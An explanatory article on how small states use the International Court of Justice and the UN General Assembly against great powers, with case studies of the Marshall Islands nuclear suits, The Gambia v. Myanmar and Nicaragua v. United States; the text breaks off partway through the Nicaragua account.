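# Weak states' use of international courts and assemblies against great powers

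## Formal equality and the bodies that apply it

Under international law every state has the same legal standing, whatever its size or power. Lawyers call this rule formal equality, or sovereign equality, and it is the first principle listed in the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN. The Maldives and China, for example, have the same capacity to sign treaties, bring claims in their own name and cast a vote. Small states have used that capacity against states they could not coerce, by suing them, asking a court for opinions about their conduct and outvoting them in the UN General Assembly.

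A great power here is a permanent member of the UN Security Council or a state of comparable military and economic weight. A weak state is one that could not use force or economic pressure to make the great power it faces change course, so a state may be weak in one dispute but not in another. A lever is a legal or voting procedure through which a weak state can make a great power's conduct more damaging to that power, or change the rules that apply to it. People have long disagreed about whether such levers have any effect.

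### Melos and Estonia

In 416 BC Athens sent a fleet to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta, and demanded that it submit. The historian Thucydides recounts the negotiation as a dialogue in which the Athenian envoys decline to discuss justice. They say that justice is at issue only between parties of equal power, and that otherwise the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. The Melians answer that Athens may one day need fair treatment itself, and that an attack will drive other neutrals to the enemy. They refused to submit. Athens took the island, killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery.

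The Athenian claim is better read as a prediction than as an argument that might makes right. On this reading, a rule restrains a state only if someone can impose consequences for breaking it. Where no one can, a weak state that trusts the rule ends up worse off than one that bargains from its real position. Realists, who explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them, still hold roughly this view.

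Lennart Meri, president of Estonia from 1992 to 2001, said that "the nuclear weapon of small states is international law", as Estonia's foreign minister quoted him in New York (Estonian Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Minister Reinsalu*, 2019). In a 1996 speech, collected in *Freedom through Democracy, Security, and Unity in Diversity* (2019), Meri recalled that the democracies never recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. International law, he said, had "kept alive the continuity of Estonian statehood" through the occupation. The law did not stop Soviet troops in 1940 or send them home, but on Meri's account it preserved a legal title for half a century, so that in 1991 Estonians could restore their state rather than found a new one.

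Estonians have raised some of the best doubts about this. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a later president, agrees that small countries have far more interest in the rule of law than large ones. But in the Green European Foundation's interview *Toomas Hendrik Ilves*, he attributes the West's refusal to recognise the annexation largely to American pressure. If he is right, the rule survived because a great power backed it. Diplomaatia's *English summary* (2008) introduces an article by the legal scholar Lauri Mälksoo, who asked whether Estonia can really rely on international law as India and Pakistan rely on their nuclear weapons. The question is awkward for Meri because a nuclear state can use its deterrent alone, while a legal right is worth little until other states act on it. After the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its leader in January 2026, the chair of the Estonian parliament's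 foreign affairs committee asked what remained of the legal protection that small states need to survive, as Baltic News reported in *MP: International law protecting small states is fracturing*.

The two sides in this argument disagree about whether the existence of a rule changes how third states behave, and whether the change is ever large enough to matter to the state under attack. Neither side has to believe that a rule stops an army.

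### The rule and its exception

Article 2(1) of the Charter bases the UN on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". A state's rights therefore do not depend on its size, and a weak state can make a claim against a great power. But equality also means that no state has authority over another, and no court has authority over a state that has not accepted it, so a great power that has not consented can decline to answer the claim. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, held in 1923 that no state can be compelled to submit a dispute to a tribunal without its consent, in a case concerning Soviet Russia, which had refused to take part. In Just Security's *Courts in Wartime*, a lawyer who has represented Mauritius, The Gambia and other states quotes the passage and adds that the principle still stands.

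The UN Charter makes one large exception to formal equality in the Security Council. Five of the Council's fifteen members sit permanently: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 25, every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions, which can include sanctions and the use of force. Under Article 27(3), a decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any of the five can veto it by voting against it.

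The UN Charter partly limits the veto. A Security Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully under Chapter VI. This duty does not extend to votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII, where it would have more effect.

The five permanent members can also block any attempt to remove their privilege. An amendment to the Charter needs ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five. Suspending or expelling a member requires a recommendation from the Council, where each of the five has a veto, so the other 188 states cannot expel a permanent member against its will.

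### The Court

The International Court of Justice in The Hague (the Court) is the UN's main court for states. It has fifteen judges, no two from the same country. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect them for nine years. The veto does not apply to these elections, and Russia lost its seat in 2023 (Meduza, *Russia loses International Court of Justice seat for the first time in history*, 2023).

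The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the treaty that governs the court's work, sets out procedures that treat states as formally equal. Only states can be parties to a case. Each files written pleadings and then argues orally. A party with no judge of its nationality on the bench may choose a judge ad hoc for the case, who takes part "on terms of complete equality" with the others. The judges decide by majority, and the president breaks a tie. They must give reasons for their judgment, and neither party can appeal it.

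Two further rules matter when the defendant is powerful. The Court decides any dispute over its own jurisdiction. If a state does not appear, the Court can still find for its opponent once satisfied that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law.

Equal treatment helped the stronger party in Ukraine's case against Russia over allegations of genocide. Ukraine had chosen a judge ad hoc, and Russia, which no longer had a judge of its own on the Court, chose one too. In December 2025 the Court voted eleven to four to admit Russia's counter-claims (*The Allegations of Genocide Case and Russia's Judge Ad Hoc*, EJIL: Talk!).

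When the International Court of Justice held hearings in February 2024 on Israel's occupation of the Palestinian territories, the last state to speak was the Maldives, with just over 500,000 people. It had as much time as China or the United States, according to JusticeInfo's *Is the ICJ the new "nuclear weapon" of small states?*. A lawyer writing in Just Security contends that in court both sides have equal time, an equal right of reply and an equal burden of persuasion, and that no judge can veto the outcome. When negotiations have failed, a smaller state may have few other places to meet a stronger one on similar terms.

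That argument comes from an advocate defending their own profession, but it is hard to fault on procedure. It does not cover differences in resources. Under the Statute, each side normally pays its own costs, and years of litigation strain a small treasury more than a large one.

Equality in the courtroom does not carry over to enforcement. Under Article 94(1) of the UN Charter, every member "undertakes to comply" with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If the loser does not comply with a judgment, Article 94(2) lets the winner turn to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary", recommend or decide on measures to give effect to it. The Council has never used that power, as Wiheba (2024) notes in a Harvard Law School primer.

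A permanent member of the UN Security Council that loses a case at the International Court of Justice is legally obliged to comply. But as Cuéllar and Hathaway (2024) point out in *The International Court of Justice's Balancing Act*, each of the five permanent members can veto any attempt at enforcement. The duty to abstain from voting offers no obvious help, since Article 94 of the UN Charter, which covers enforcement, is outside the chapter to which that duty applies.

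### The General Assembly

Every UN member sits in the General Assembly and has one vote under Article 18 of the Charter. UN News' *What is the International Court of Justice and why does it matter?* gives the membership as 193, so the five permanent members of the Security Council together hold less than three per cent of the votes, and none of them has a veto in the Assembly. "Important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget, need two thirds of the members present and voting. Other questions need a simple majority. If every state voted, the thresholds would be 129 and 97, and small states could reach either without a great power's vote.

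The drafters could accept equal voting in the Assembly because they gave it little power to make binding decisions. It may discuss almost any matter within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations, but the recipients are free to refuse them. Under Article 12, the Assembly is not supposed to make recommendations about a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks, though in practice the two bodies now often take up the same conflict in parallel.

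The Assembly's firmer powers concern the UN itself. It approves the budget and decides what share each member pays. A state two full years behind on its contributions loses its vote unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. The Assembly also elects the ten non-permanent members of the Council and may put legal questions to the Court.

### Three levers compared

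The International Court of Justice and the UN General Assembly give a weak state three tools. A contentious case is a lawsuit between states that ends in a judgment binding on the parties. An advisory opinion is the Court's answer to a legal question from a UN body. A resolution is a text that the Assembly's members adopt by vote.

| Lever | Who can start it | Does it need the great power's consent? | Does the result bind the great power? |
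|---|---|---|---|
| Contentious case | One state, acting alone | Yes, either for the case itself or in advance | Yes, and without appeal |
| Advisory opinion | A majority in the Assembly, or another authorised UN body | No | No |
| Assembly resolution | A majority, or two thirds on important questions | No | No, except on internal matters such as the budget |

None of the levers in the table binds a great power without its consent. A weak state can get a binding result if its opponent has agreed to be judged. Otherwise, it can proceed over the opponent's objection, but the opponent may lawfully treat the result as advice.

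A state can be sued at the International Court of Justice only with its consent, but it may have given that consent years earlier, in a treaty that sends disputes to the Court or in an optional clause declaration (an advance acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction towards other states that have made one), and may regret it by the time another state sues. The Court's advisory opinions are, in its own words, "only advisory and not binding", but they still have legal content. They come from the same judges who would decide a contentious case, and those judges apply the same law.

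The advisory route is also hard to block. Only the Assembly and the Security Council may ask the Court about any legal question; the UN's specialised agencies must keep to their own fields. The Court may decline a request, but *Lawmaking through advisory opinions* explains that it has limited this discretion to "compelling reasons", and had never refused a request on that ground when the study appeared. The Council, where the veto applies, has requested one opinion in more than seventy years, by Wiheba's count. A weak state therefore has to go through the Assembly, where it needs a majority. A state without that support can only bring a contentious case.

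### What a lever can deliver

A weak state that uses international law against a great power might gain any of six things. Asking which of them it gained is more useful than asking whether the law "works", which invites a yes or a no.

- Changed conduct: the great power does what the judgment, opinion or resolution calls for, whatever its motive. Libya withdrew its forces after the Court ruled for Chad in their territorial dispute in 1994.
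- Compensation: in 2022 the Court awarded the Democratic Republic of the Congo about $330 million from Uganda for the damage of a war. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion.
- Political cost: other governments, or the great power's own public, treat it worse than they otherwise would have. Cuéllar and Hathaway think that the Court's ruling against Russia's invasion of Ukraine, an interim order of March 2022, probably made many states readier to send Ukraine money and arms.
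- A new or clarified rule, which other states can cite long after the dispute is over. The lawyer in Just Security argues that the Court's earlier judgments on self-defence gave governments a principled ground for rejecting Russia's claim to be defending itself in 2022.
- Bargaining power: a legal finding improves the terms a weak state can get in negotiation. In May 2025 the Court found that a document of 1974, on which Gabon had based its claim to several islands, was not a treaty with the force of law on the matter. Equatorial Guinea no longer has to negotiate around it.
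- A place on the agenda: governments have to discuss what some of them would sooner have left alone. Heidi Matthews, a legal scholar at York University in Toronto, told JusticeInfo that the Assembly used its request for an opinion on Palestine in just this way.

Libya, Uganda and Gabon are not great powers, and Libya had agreed with Chad to take their dispute to the Court. Their cases show what a weak state can gain by going to court, but leave open whether a permanent member of the Security Council would ever concede as much. Withdrawals and payments are a matter of record, but political damage to the opposing state is much harder to verify. For example, governments had many reasons to arm Ukraine in 2022, and no one can know what they would have done without the Court's order.

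The Court can also narrow a weak state's claims. Iryna Marchuk, a lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, told JusticeInfo that it had cut down Ukraine's claims against Russia, and described this caution as habitual. The lawyer in Just Security, though enthusiastic about the level playing field, warns that repeated defiance in prominent cases can make non-compliance look normal. When a large state ignores the Court in a case brought by a small one, other large states may conclude that they can do the same.

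## Consent to be sued and the Marshall Islands cases

To sue a great power at the Court, a weak state must identify an act by which that power agreed to be sued. The Court's Statute and rules recognise four such acts, which differ mainly in how much a state knows about the case when it consents.

Two states can sign a special agreement, a treaty that sends one existing dispute to the Court and defines the question for the judges. Libya and Chad signed one, as did Britain and France over some islets in the Channel, which the Court awarded to Britain in 1953. A great power has no reason to sign unless it would rather risk losing than leave the dispute open.

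A state can also consent by joining a treaty on another subject, such as genocide or civil aviation, that has a clause sending disputes about the treaty to the Court. About 300 treaties have one. The state consents before it knows who will sue it or why, though it can often opt out of the clause by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or limits some of its obligations under the treaty.

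An optional clause declaration covers legal disputes in general, not only those about one treaty, subject to any exceptions the state writes in.

Finally, a state can consent after another state has sued it. The Court's rules let the applicant file without any basis for jurisdiction and invite the other state to accept jurisdiction. The Court takes no action in the case until that state accepts. France accepted such an invitation from Djibouti, a former French colony, in 2006. Two years later the Court found that France had broken a treaty on judicial assistance by refusing Djibouti's request for a case file without giving reasons. Djibouti did not get the file, and the finding was its only remedy.

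The Court held in 1953, in a suit by Liechtenstein against Guatemala, that a declaration which expires after the case begins still binds the state for that case. If the declaration ends even a day before filing, the applicant usually cannot rely on it. A weak state therefore has good reason to keep its plans to sue secret, so that the other state does not withdraw its declaration first.

### Declarations and their exceptions

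About 75 of the UN's 193 members have an optional clause declaration in force. Among the permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has one. France ended its declaration in January 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific, and the United States withdrew its own in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it. The People's Republic of China disowned the declaration of the Nationalist government in 1972. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever made one.

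Article 36(2) of the Statute makes a declaration effective only towards a state "accepting the same obligation". Under this rule of reciprocity, the Court has jurisdiction only over what both states' declarations cover, so a defendant can rely on an exception that appears only in the other side's declaration. A great power that includes a broad exception in its declaration therefore also makes that exception available to any state it sues. Norway used this rule against France in 1957. France's declaration excluded any matter that France itself considered domestic. Norway's declaration had no such exception, but Norway invoked the French one, declared that the dispute over its loans was domestic, and won.

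Reservations have few limits, and states draft them with particular opponents in mind. Britain excludes disputes with any country that "is or has been" a member of the Commonwealth. It added the words about past membership in 2004, when Mauritius was considering leaving the Commonwealth to sue over the Chagos Islands. Britain and India have both excluded suits by any state whose declaration is less than twelve months old, which prevents a state from making a declaration and suing immediately.

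The Marshall Islands evidently timed its case with these conditions in mind. According to the International Court of Justice's *Marshall Islands v. United Kingdom* (2016), the country deposited its declaration on 24 April 2013 and filed its case exactly one year later, on 24 April 2014.

### Nine applications

The Marshall Islands, a chain of Pacific atolls, had a little over 50,000 people when it brought its cases. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958, and for most of that period it administered the islands under a UN trusteeship. The largest test, Bravo in 1954, was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout reached inhabited atolls. Tony deBrum, who later led the litigation as foreign minister, saw the flash when he was nine.

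The Marshall Islands became self-governing under a compact with the United States, which took effect in 1986. The United States defends the country and supplies much of its budget, and a settlement attached to the compact closed off further claims for compensation over the nuclear tests. In its 2014 lawsuits, the Marshall Islands instead sought to have the nuclear-armed states negotiate disarmament.

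The duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1968 (the NPT), under which most states gave up nuclear weapons while five were allowed to keep theirs for the time being. In return, each party undertook in Article VI "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice considered that article in 1996, when the General Assembly asked it whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful. The judges divided on much of the answer, but they agreed unanimously that states must both pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. The last quoted phrase does not appear in Article VI, and it extended the duty to negotiate into a duty to reach a result.

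That opinion was advisory, so the Marshall Islands sought a binding judgment to the same effect that would name the states in breach. On 24 April 2014 it filed applications against all nine states known or believed to have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had optional clause declarations in force. The Marshall Islands invited the other six to consent, but none did, so those cases never started.

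India and Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so the Marshall Islands had to argue in its cases against them that the duty to negotiate had become customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states through their general practice. In its case against Britain, it could also rely on the treaty. It accused Britain of opposing most states' efforts to start negotiations while modernising its own arsenal, and asked the Court to order Britain to take all necessary steps within one year, if need be by starting the negotiations itself.

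Britain raised preliminary objections, which are arguments that a court should not hear a case. One was that there was no dispute for the Court to decide.

### A lawsuit without a dispute

The Court can only settle disputes, so it has no jurisdiction without one. Its forerunner gave the standard definition of a dispute in 1924, as a disagreement on a point of law or fact, or a conflict of legal views or interests. In later cases, the Court added that one side must positively oppose the other's claim. For most of the Court's history this condition was easy to meet, since a state that defends itself in court against an accusation plainly disagrees with it.

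On 5 October 2016 the International Court of Justice made it harder for an applicant to show that a dispute exists. Under the test in the Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), the evidence must show that the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware", that the applicant positively opposed its views. In principle, this awareness must have existed on the day the applicant filed. Neither the application nor later statements in court can create a dispute that did not exist on that day, because a state would otherwise have no chance to respond to a complaint before being sued over it.

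The Marshall Islands offered four kinds of evidence, and the Court rejected each.

The Marshall Islands pointed first to its own public statements. In September 2013 its foreign minister had urged all nuclear weapon states to intensify their efforts on disarmament, which the Court read as encouragement, not as an accusation of illegality. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, the Marshall Islands went further and said that states with nuclear arsenals were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations". But the conference was about the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, Britain did not attend, and the statement did not specify what Britain had done wrong. The Court therefore found that the statement did not call for a British reply, and it inferred nothing from Britain's silence.

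The filing of the case and the arguments in court came too late to establish that a dispute existed. Votes in the General Assembly could not settle the question, because a resolution often contains many propositions, and a vote against the whole does not show a state's position on each. Britain's conduct, including the renewal of its nuclear weapons, did not establish a dispute either, because the Marshall Islands had never complained specifically about that conduct, so Britain could not have known that it was defying a claim.

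The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and President Ronny Abraham's casting vote decided it for Britain. India and Pakistan won their cases nine to seven. The tallies differed because Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf voted with the majority in those two cases but against Britain, where he thought the evidence was stronger.

### Was the awareness test justified?

Yusuf's objections deserve attention because he was not simply the Marshall Islands' ally. In his *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Yusuf* (2016), he argued that the respondent's awareness of the applicant's position had never been a condition before. The majority cited two precedents, from Nicaragua's suit against Colombia and Georgia's suit against Russia. Yusuf read them as noting such awareness only in passing, which does not make it a legal requirement.

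Yusuf also found a contradiction in the Court's reasoning. The Court repeated that an applicant need not give notice before suing under an optional clause declaration, but then required the respondent to be aware of the claim. Yusuf asked how a state could become aware of a claim without some sort of notice. He also doubted that judges should probe the "mental processes" of states, and questioned whether states have any.

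The majority had a partial answer, since a government can learn that another accuses it of illegality without receiving a formal letter, for example from a speech that names it. Judge Hisashi Owada, who voted with the majority, argued that this awareness had turned disagreement into a legal dispute in all the earlier cases, even if the Court had never put it that way. There is also some merit in letting a state answer a charge before it becomes a defendant, because it might change its conduct.

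The facts support the majority less well. Britain had opposed General Assembly resolutions calling for immediate negotiations on a disarmament convention, and ministers had defended a step-by-step approach. Yusuf thought that this record, read with the Nayarit statement, showed the beginnings of a dispute, which the court proceedings then made unmistakable. Before the application, the British government very likely knew that some states considered its policy a breach of Article VI, though it may not have known that the Marshall Islands was about to become one of them.

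Even if there was a defect, the Marshall Islands could have corrected it with a letter. Yusuf recalled that the Court had refused to dismiss cases over such defects. In 1984 it said it would "make no sense" to have Nicaragua start again when Nicaragua was fully entitled to do so. In his view, an awareness test only leads applicants to write to the respondent and file again.

Judge Peter Tomka saw a worse danger, that a state warned of a case can withdraw or amend its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction before the application arrives. His point matters more to a weak state than any of the doctrinal objections, because the warning gives the respondent time to remove the applicant's only basis for bringing the case.

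Tomka rejected the finding that there was no dispute, but he joined the majority in refusing to let the case proceed, which made the vote on that point nine to seven in the British case. He reasoned that disarmament depends on all the nuclear powers together. In his view, a court cannot sensibly judge whether one of them has negotiated in good faith without knowing what the others were prepared to accept, and most of the others were absent from the proceedings.

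Six of the eight judges who sided with Britain came from nuclear-armed states: Britain itself, China, France, India, Russia and the United States. No judge from such a state voted the other way. The other two who sided with Britain, Owada and the Italian judge Giorgio Gaja, came from countries under American nuclear protection, but so did James Crawford of Australia, who dissented. This pattern is some evidence, though not proof, against the view that the Court is indifferent to power. Abraham, who is French, explained that he had expressed reservations about the stricter case law when the Court first developed it, but felt bound to follow it.

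### What followed

Owada suggested that a new application might survive, since Britain now certainly knew of the claim. But at the end of December 2014, eight months after the Marshall Islands sued, Britain had amended its declaration to exclude any claim substantially the same as one that the same state, or another, had already submitted to the Court. Although the amendment did not affect the pending case, it made a second attempt very difficult.

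In February 2017 Britain went further, amending its declaration to exclude any dispute connected with nuclear disarmament or nuclear weapons unless the four other nuclear weapon states under the NPT (China, France, Russia and the United States) have also consented and are parties to the case. This condition is close to Tomka's reasoning, and nobody can expect to meet it. Britain also requires a prospective applicant to give six months' written notice of its claim and its intention to sue, but keeps the right to change its own reservations with immediate effect.

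Together, those two terms give Britain half a year to exclude any claim it does not want to answer. It remains the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration, and it may well choose not to use this power, since doing so during a dispute would look bad. But weak states have largely lost the legal protection that an advance acceptance is supposed to give them. Pakistan also replaced its declaration, in March 2017, and the new one excludes matters of national security.

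On the day it filed in The Hague, the Marshall Islands also sued the United States in a federal court in California for breach of Article VI. The court dismissed the case in February 2015, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2017. The appeal judges held that Article VI was not directly enforceable in American courts and that the political branches of government should decide when and how to negotiate disarmament. No court ruled on the merits of the claim against the United States, which had tested its nuclear weapons on the islands.

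No nuclear-armed state changed its policy because of these suits, and the law on jurisdiction became less favourable to later applicants. The Marshall Islands did draw attention to Article VI among judges and governments that might have preferred to avoid it. States without nuclear weapons soon took the disagreement to a forum that did not need the nuclear-armed states' consent, and in 2017 they adopted a treaty banning the weapons.

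### Suing over harm to others

Because of the dispute requirement, the Court did not reach the question of whether the Marshall Islands was entitled to sue Britain. The country had suffered from American nuclear tests, but Britain's failure to negotiate may have injured it no differently from everyone else. If so, it would have needed some other basis for suing.

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim. Traditionally, a state had standing only for injuries to itself or its nationals. In 1966 Ethiopia and Liberia lost a case about South Africa's rule over what is now Namibia because the Court found that they had no legal right of their own at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and there too the president's casting vote decided the outcome. Many African and Asian governments lost faith in the Court for years afterwards.

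The Court has since changed its position considerably. Some treaties protect an interest that all the parties share, such as the prevention of torture or genocide, and each party owes its duties to all the others. These duties are called *erga omnes partes*, Latin for "towards all parties", and any party can sue over a breach of them, even if it was not injured. The Court first upheld a claim on this ground in 2012, in Belgium's case against Senegal for failing to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former ruler of Chad.

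Standing of this kind allows more states to sue, but the Court still cannot judge a state without its consent. In 1991 Portugal sued Australia for making a treaty with Indonesia to exploit the seabed off East Timor, which Indonesia occupied at the time. In 1995 the Court agreed that the duty to respect the East Timorese right to self-determination was owed to all states. But it could not rule on the claim without judging Indonesia, which had not consented. The Court explained that the nature of a duty is a separate question from whether a state has consented to be judged on it.

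### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The fullest use of this standing so far began in November 2019, when The Gambia, a West African state of under three million people, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention of 1948. In 2017 Myanmar's army had carried out what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country, and more than 700,000 people had fled to Bangladesh. Courthouse News (2026) describes the filing as unusual because The Gambia is far from Myanmar and the violence did not directly affect it.

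Bangladesh was the obvious state to sue Myanmar, because it was the most affected state apart from Myanmar itself. But when Bangladesh joined the Genocide Convention, it declared that disputes could go to the International Court of Justice only with the consent of all parties in each case, so it was poorly placed to sue without Myanmar's agreement. The Gambia had made no such reservation, and Myanmar had not opted out of the clause that lets states bring disputes to the Court, so The Gambia was free to sue.

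Myanmar raised four preliminary objections, listed in the International Court of Justice's *Gambie c. Myanmar* (2022). It argued that the real applicant was the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a body of 57 states that had encouraged and helped finance the suit but could not sue because it was not a state. It denied that a dispute had existed. It invoked a reservation to Article VIII of the Convention, which concerns appeals to UN bodies. It also argued that an uninjured state had no standing.

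The Court rejected all four objections. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* gives the vote to hear the case as fifteen to one. The Gambia had sued in its own name, and its motives and backers did not change that. It also met the test that defeated the Marshall Islands, which was to show that a dispute existed. A month before filing, The Gambia had sent Myanmar a diplomatic note accusing it of breaching the Convention. Myanmar did not reply, and the Court held that such a serious accusation called for a reply. The month's warning did not harm The Gambia's case, because a state can normally make a reservation to a treaty clause only when it joins the treaty, whereas Britain can amend its declaration at short notice.

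On 19 November 2026 the Court found that Myanmar had committed genocide. AFP's *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026) reported that the Court had never before held a state responsible for committing the crime. The main vote was nine to six. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide based on the judgment and the joint dissent, the Court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead and found that Myanmar's forces had partly or wholly destroyed some 392 villages. The six dissenters accepted that serious violations had taken place but disagreed about intent. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group at least in part, and a court may infer that intent from conduct only if there is no other reasonable explanation. The dissenters thought that forced displacement or collective punishment was a reasonable explanation.

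The remedies extend the older idea of standing further than the finding on genocide does. Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig explain in EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) that the Court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. The UN's International Law Commission had proposed in 2001 that such states have a right to request it, while admitting that this was partly new law. Myanmar objected that almost no practice supported the right. The Court nevertheless ordered Myanmar to restore what the victims had lost and, where that is impossible, to compensate them. Myanmar must let displaced Rohingya return safely, and has two years to report on restitution and propose compensation. The Court declined to order Myanmar to give all Rohingya citizenship because it considered this beyond the proper scope of its order.

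The Rohingya cannot appear before the Court themselves, so they depend on The Gambia to press their claims. Bajpai (2026), in *Standing Is Not Representation*, asks who will speak for them when compensation is settled. An uninjured state can also lose interest in the claim or trade it for something it wants more.

AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) quotes Myanmar's government calling the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment". If the government refuses to comply, the Security Council is one possible route to enforcement, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Myanmar* (2026). It is too early to know what the Rohingya will receive.

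Myanmar is not a great power. It has no Security Council veto and few ways to punish The Gambia. The judgment establishes that a small, uninjured state can win a finding of genocide and an order for reparation, and nothing in its reasoning on standing would exempt a permanent member of the Council. To sue a permanent member, however, a small state would first need a jurisdiction clause that binds the defendant, and it might still be unwilling to take the political risk on others' behalf.

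### The treaty clauses that still bind great powers

The permanent members of the Security Council differ more in their treaty commitments than in their declarations on the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction. The Genocide Convention and the 1965 convention against racial discrimination are especially useful to an applicant because nearly every state has joined them and both contain a clause allowing disputes to be taken to the Court.

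| Permanent member | Optional clause declaration | Genocide Convention clause | Racial discrimination convention clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | None | Opted out | Opted out |
| France | None since 1974 | Bound | Bound |
| Russia | None | Bound | Bound |
| United Kingdom | In force, narrowed in 2014 and 2017 | Bound | Bound |
| United States | None since the 1980s | Only if it consents to the particular case | Only if it consents to the particular case |

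Russia can be sued under several human rights treaties because Mikhail Gorbachev's government withdrew the Soviet Union's reservations to their court clauses in 1989. Georgia and Ukraine both later relied on that decision to sue Russia.

The Court has upheld reservations to these clauses. In 1999 Yugoslavia sued the United States under the Genocide Convention over NATO's bombing campaign. The Court removed the case from its list almost at once, because the United States had not given the specific consent that its reservation requires. In 2006 the Court upheld a similar reservation by Rwanda, even though the prohibition of genocide allows no exceptions. So any party to the Convention might sue Russia, France or Britain for genocide, if it has no reservation of its own that they could invoke against it, but it could not sue China or the United States without their consent.

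A treaty clause that binds a state to accept the Court's jurisdiction also limits what the case can be about. Georgia lost its racial discrimination case in 2011 because it had not first tried to negotiate with Russia on that subject, as the treaty requires. Ukraine's main complaint in 2022 was that Russia had invaded it, but no treaty clause gave the Court jurisdiction over aggression, so Ukraine argued that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide as a pretext for war. In February 2024 the Court agreed to decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide, but held that the Genocide Convention did not let it decide whether the invasion was lawful.

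The United States has also been leaving agreements that let other states sue it at the Court, after opponents used them. In 2005 it withdrew from a protocol on consular relations under which Mexico had sued it over Mexican nationals on death row. In 2018, soon after the Palestinians sued over the move of the American embassy to Jerusalem, it announced that it would leave the corresponding protocol on diplomatic relations. Some of its older commercial treaties, including those with Denmark, Japan and South Korea, still allow disputes to be taken to the Court.

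A great power finds it harder to escape a treaty's disputes clause when the rest of the treaty is useful to it. All five permanent members belong to the Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs international civil aviation. It allows states to take disputes to the council of the UN's aviation agency and then appeal to the Court. Australia and the Netherlands used this procedure against Russia over the shooting down of a Malaysian airliner above Ukraine in 2014. The council ruled against Russia in 2025, and Russia then appealed to the Court. Russia could avoid future claims of this kind by leaving the Convention, but its airlines would lose the protection of the rules on which international flights depend.

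## A binding judgment without enforcement: Nicaragua v. United States

When Nicaragua sued in April 1984, the United States still had an optional clause declaration in force, accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Nicaragua, a country of just over three million people, could therefore sue the United States over a war that Washington was funding. Nicaragua won, but the United States rejected the judgment and never paid the compensation it owed. This makes the case the best test of what a weak state gains from a binding ruling that nobody enforces.

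### The contra war and the mines

In July 1979 the Sandinistas, a left-wing rebel movement, overthrew Anastasio Somoza, whose family had ruled Nicaragua for decades with American support. The United States at first gave the new government economic aid. It suspended the aid in January 1981 and ended it in April, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador, as the Court recounts in its judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986).

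Later that year President Ronald Reagan authorised the CIA to arm and train Nicaraguans fighting the Sandinistas. The rebels became known as the contras, short for "counter-revolutionaries". In *Letting the World Scream*, the historian Sean Byrnes (2024) writes that they killed thousands of people in murders and public executions, and that the civil war they started reached a stalemate.

In early 1984 CIA teams in speedboats laid mines in Nicaragua's harbours. The mines were small, but they exploded beside vessels ranging from fishing boats to a Soviet tanker, and marine insurance rates rose. The CIA tried to hide its part. Edgar Chamorro, a contra leader who later broke with the movement, said in Common Cause Magazine's *The CIA's Secret Propaganda Campaign* that his CIA contact had told him to claim responsibility for the mining on the contras' radio station, although the contras had "played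 no role" in it.

The press exposed the CIA's role within weeks. Barry Goldwater, one of the most conservative Republicans in the Senate, called the mining a "violation of international law". On 4 April the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution against the mining. Thirteen members had voted in favour and Britain had abstained. Nicaragua filed its case with the Court five days later.

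### Three days' notice

The American government evidently knew a lawsuit was coming. On Friday 6 April, Secretary of State George Shultz notified the UN that the American declaration would no longer cover disputes with Central American states or related to events in the region. He wrote that the change would take effect immediately and last two years. Nicaragua filed its case on Monday 9 April.

If the change was valid, Nicaragua could not rely on the declaration. But when the United States made the declaration in 1946, it promised to give six months' notice before ending it. American lawyers argued that Shultz had only modified the declaration, so the notice requirement did not apply. They also argued that Nicaragua could have withdrawn its own declaration at any moment, because it contained no notice period, and that reciprocity gave the United States the same freedom.

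The Court rejected both arguments on 26 November 1984. It held that the promise of six months' notice covered a change like this one. It said reciprocity concerns the substance of the commitments two states have accepted, including their exceptions, not formal terms such as a declaration's duration. It added that a state whose declaration has no notice period must in any case give reasonable notice, and that three days would not have been enough.

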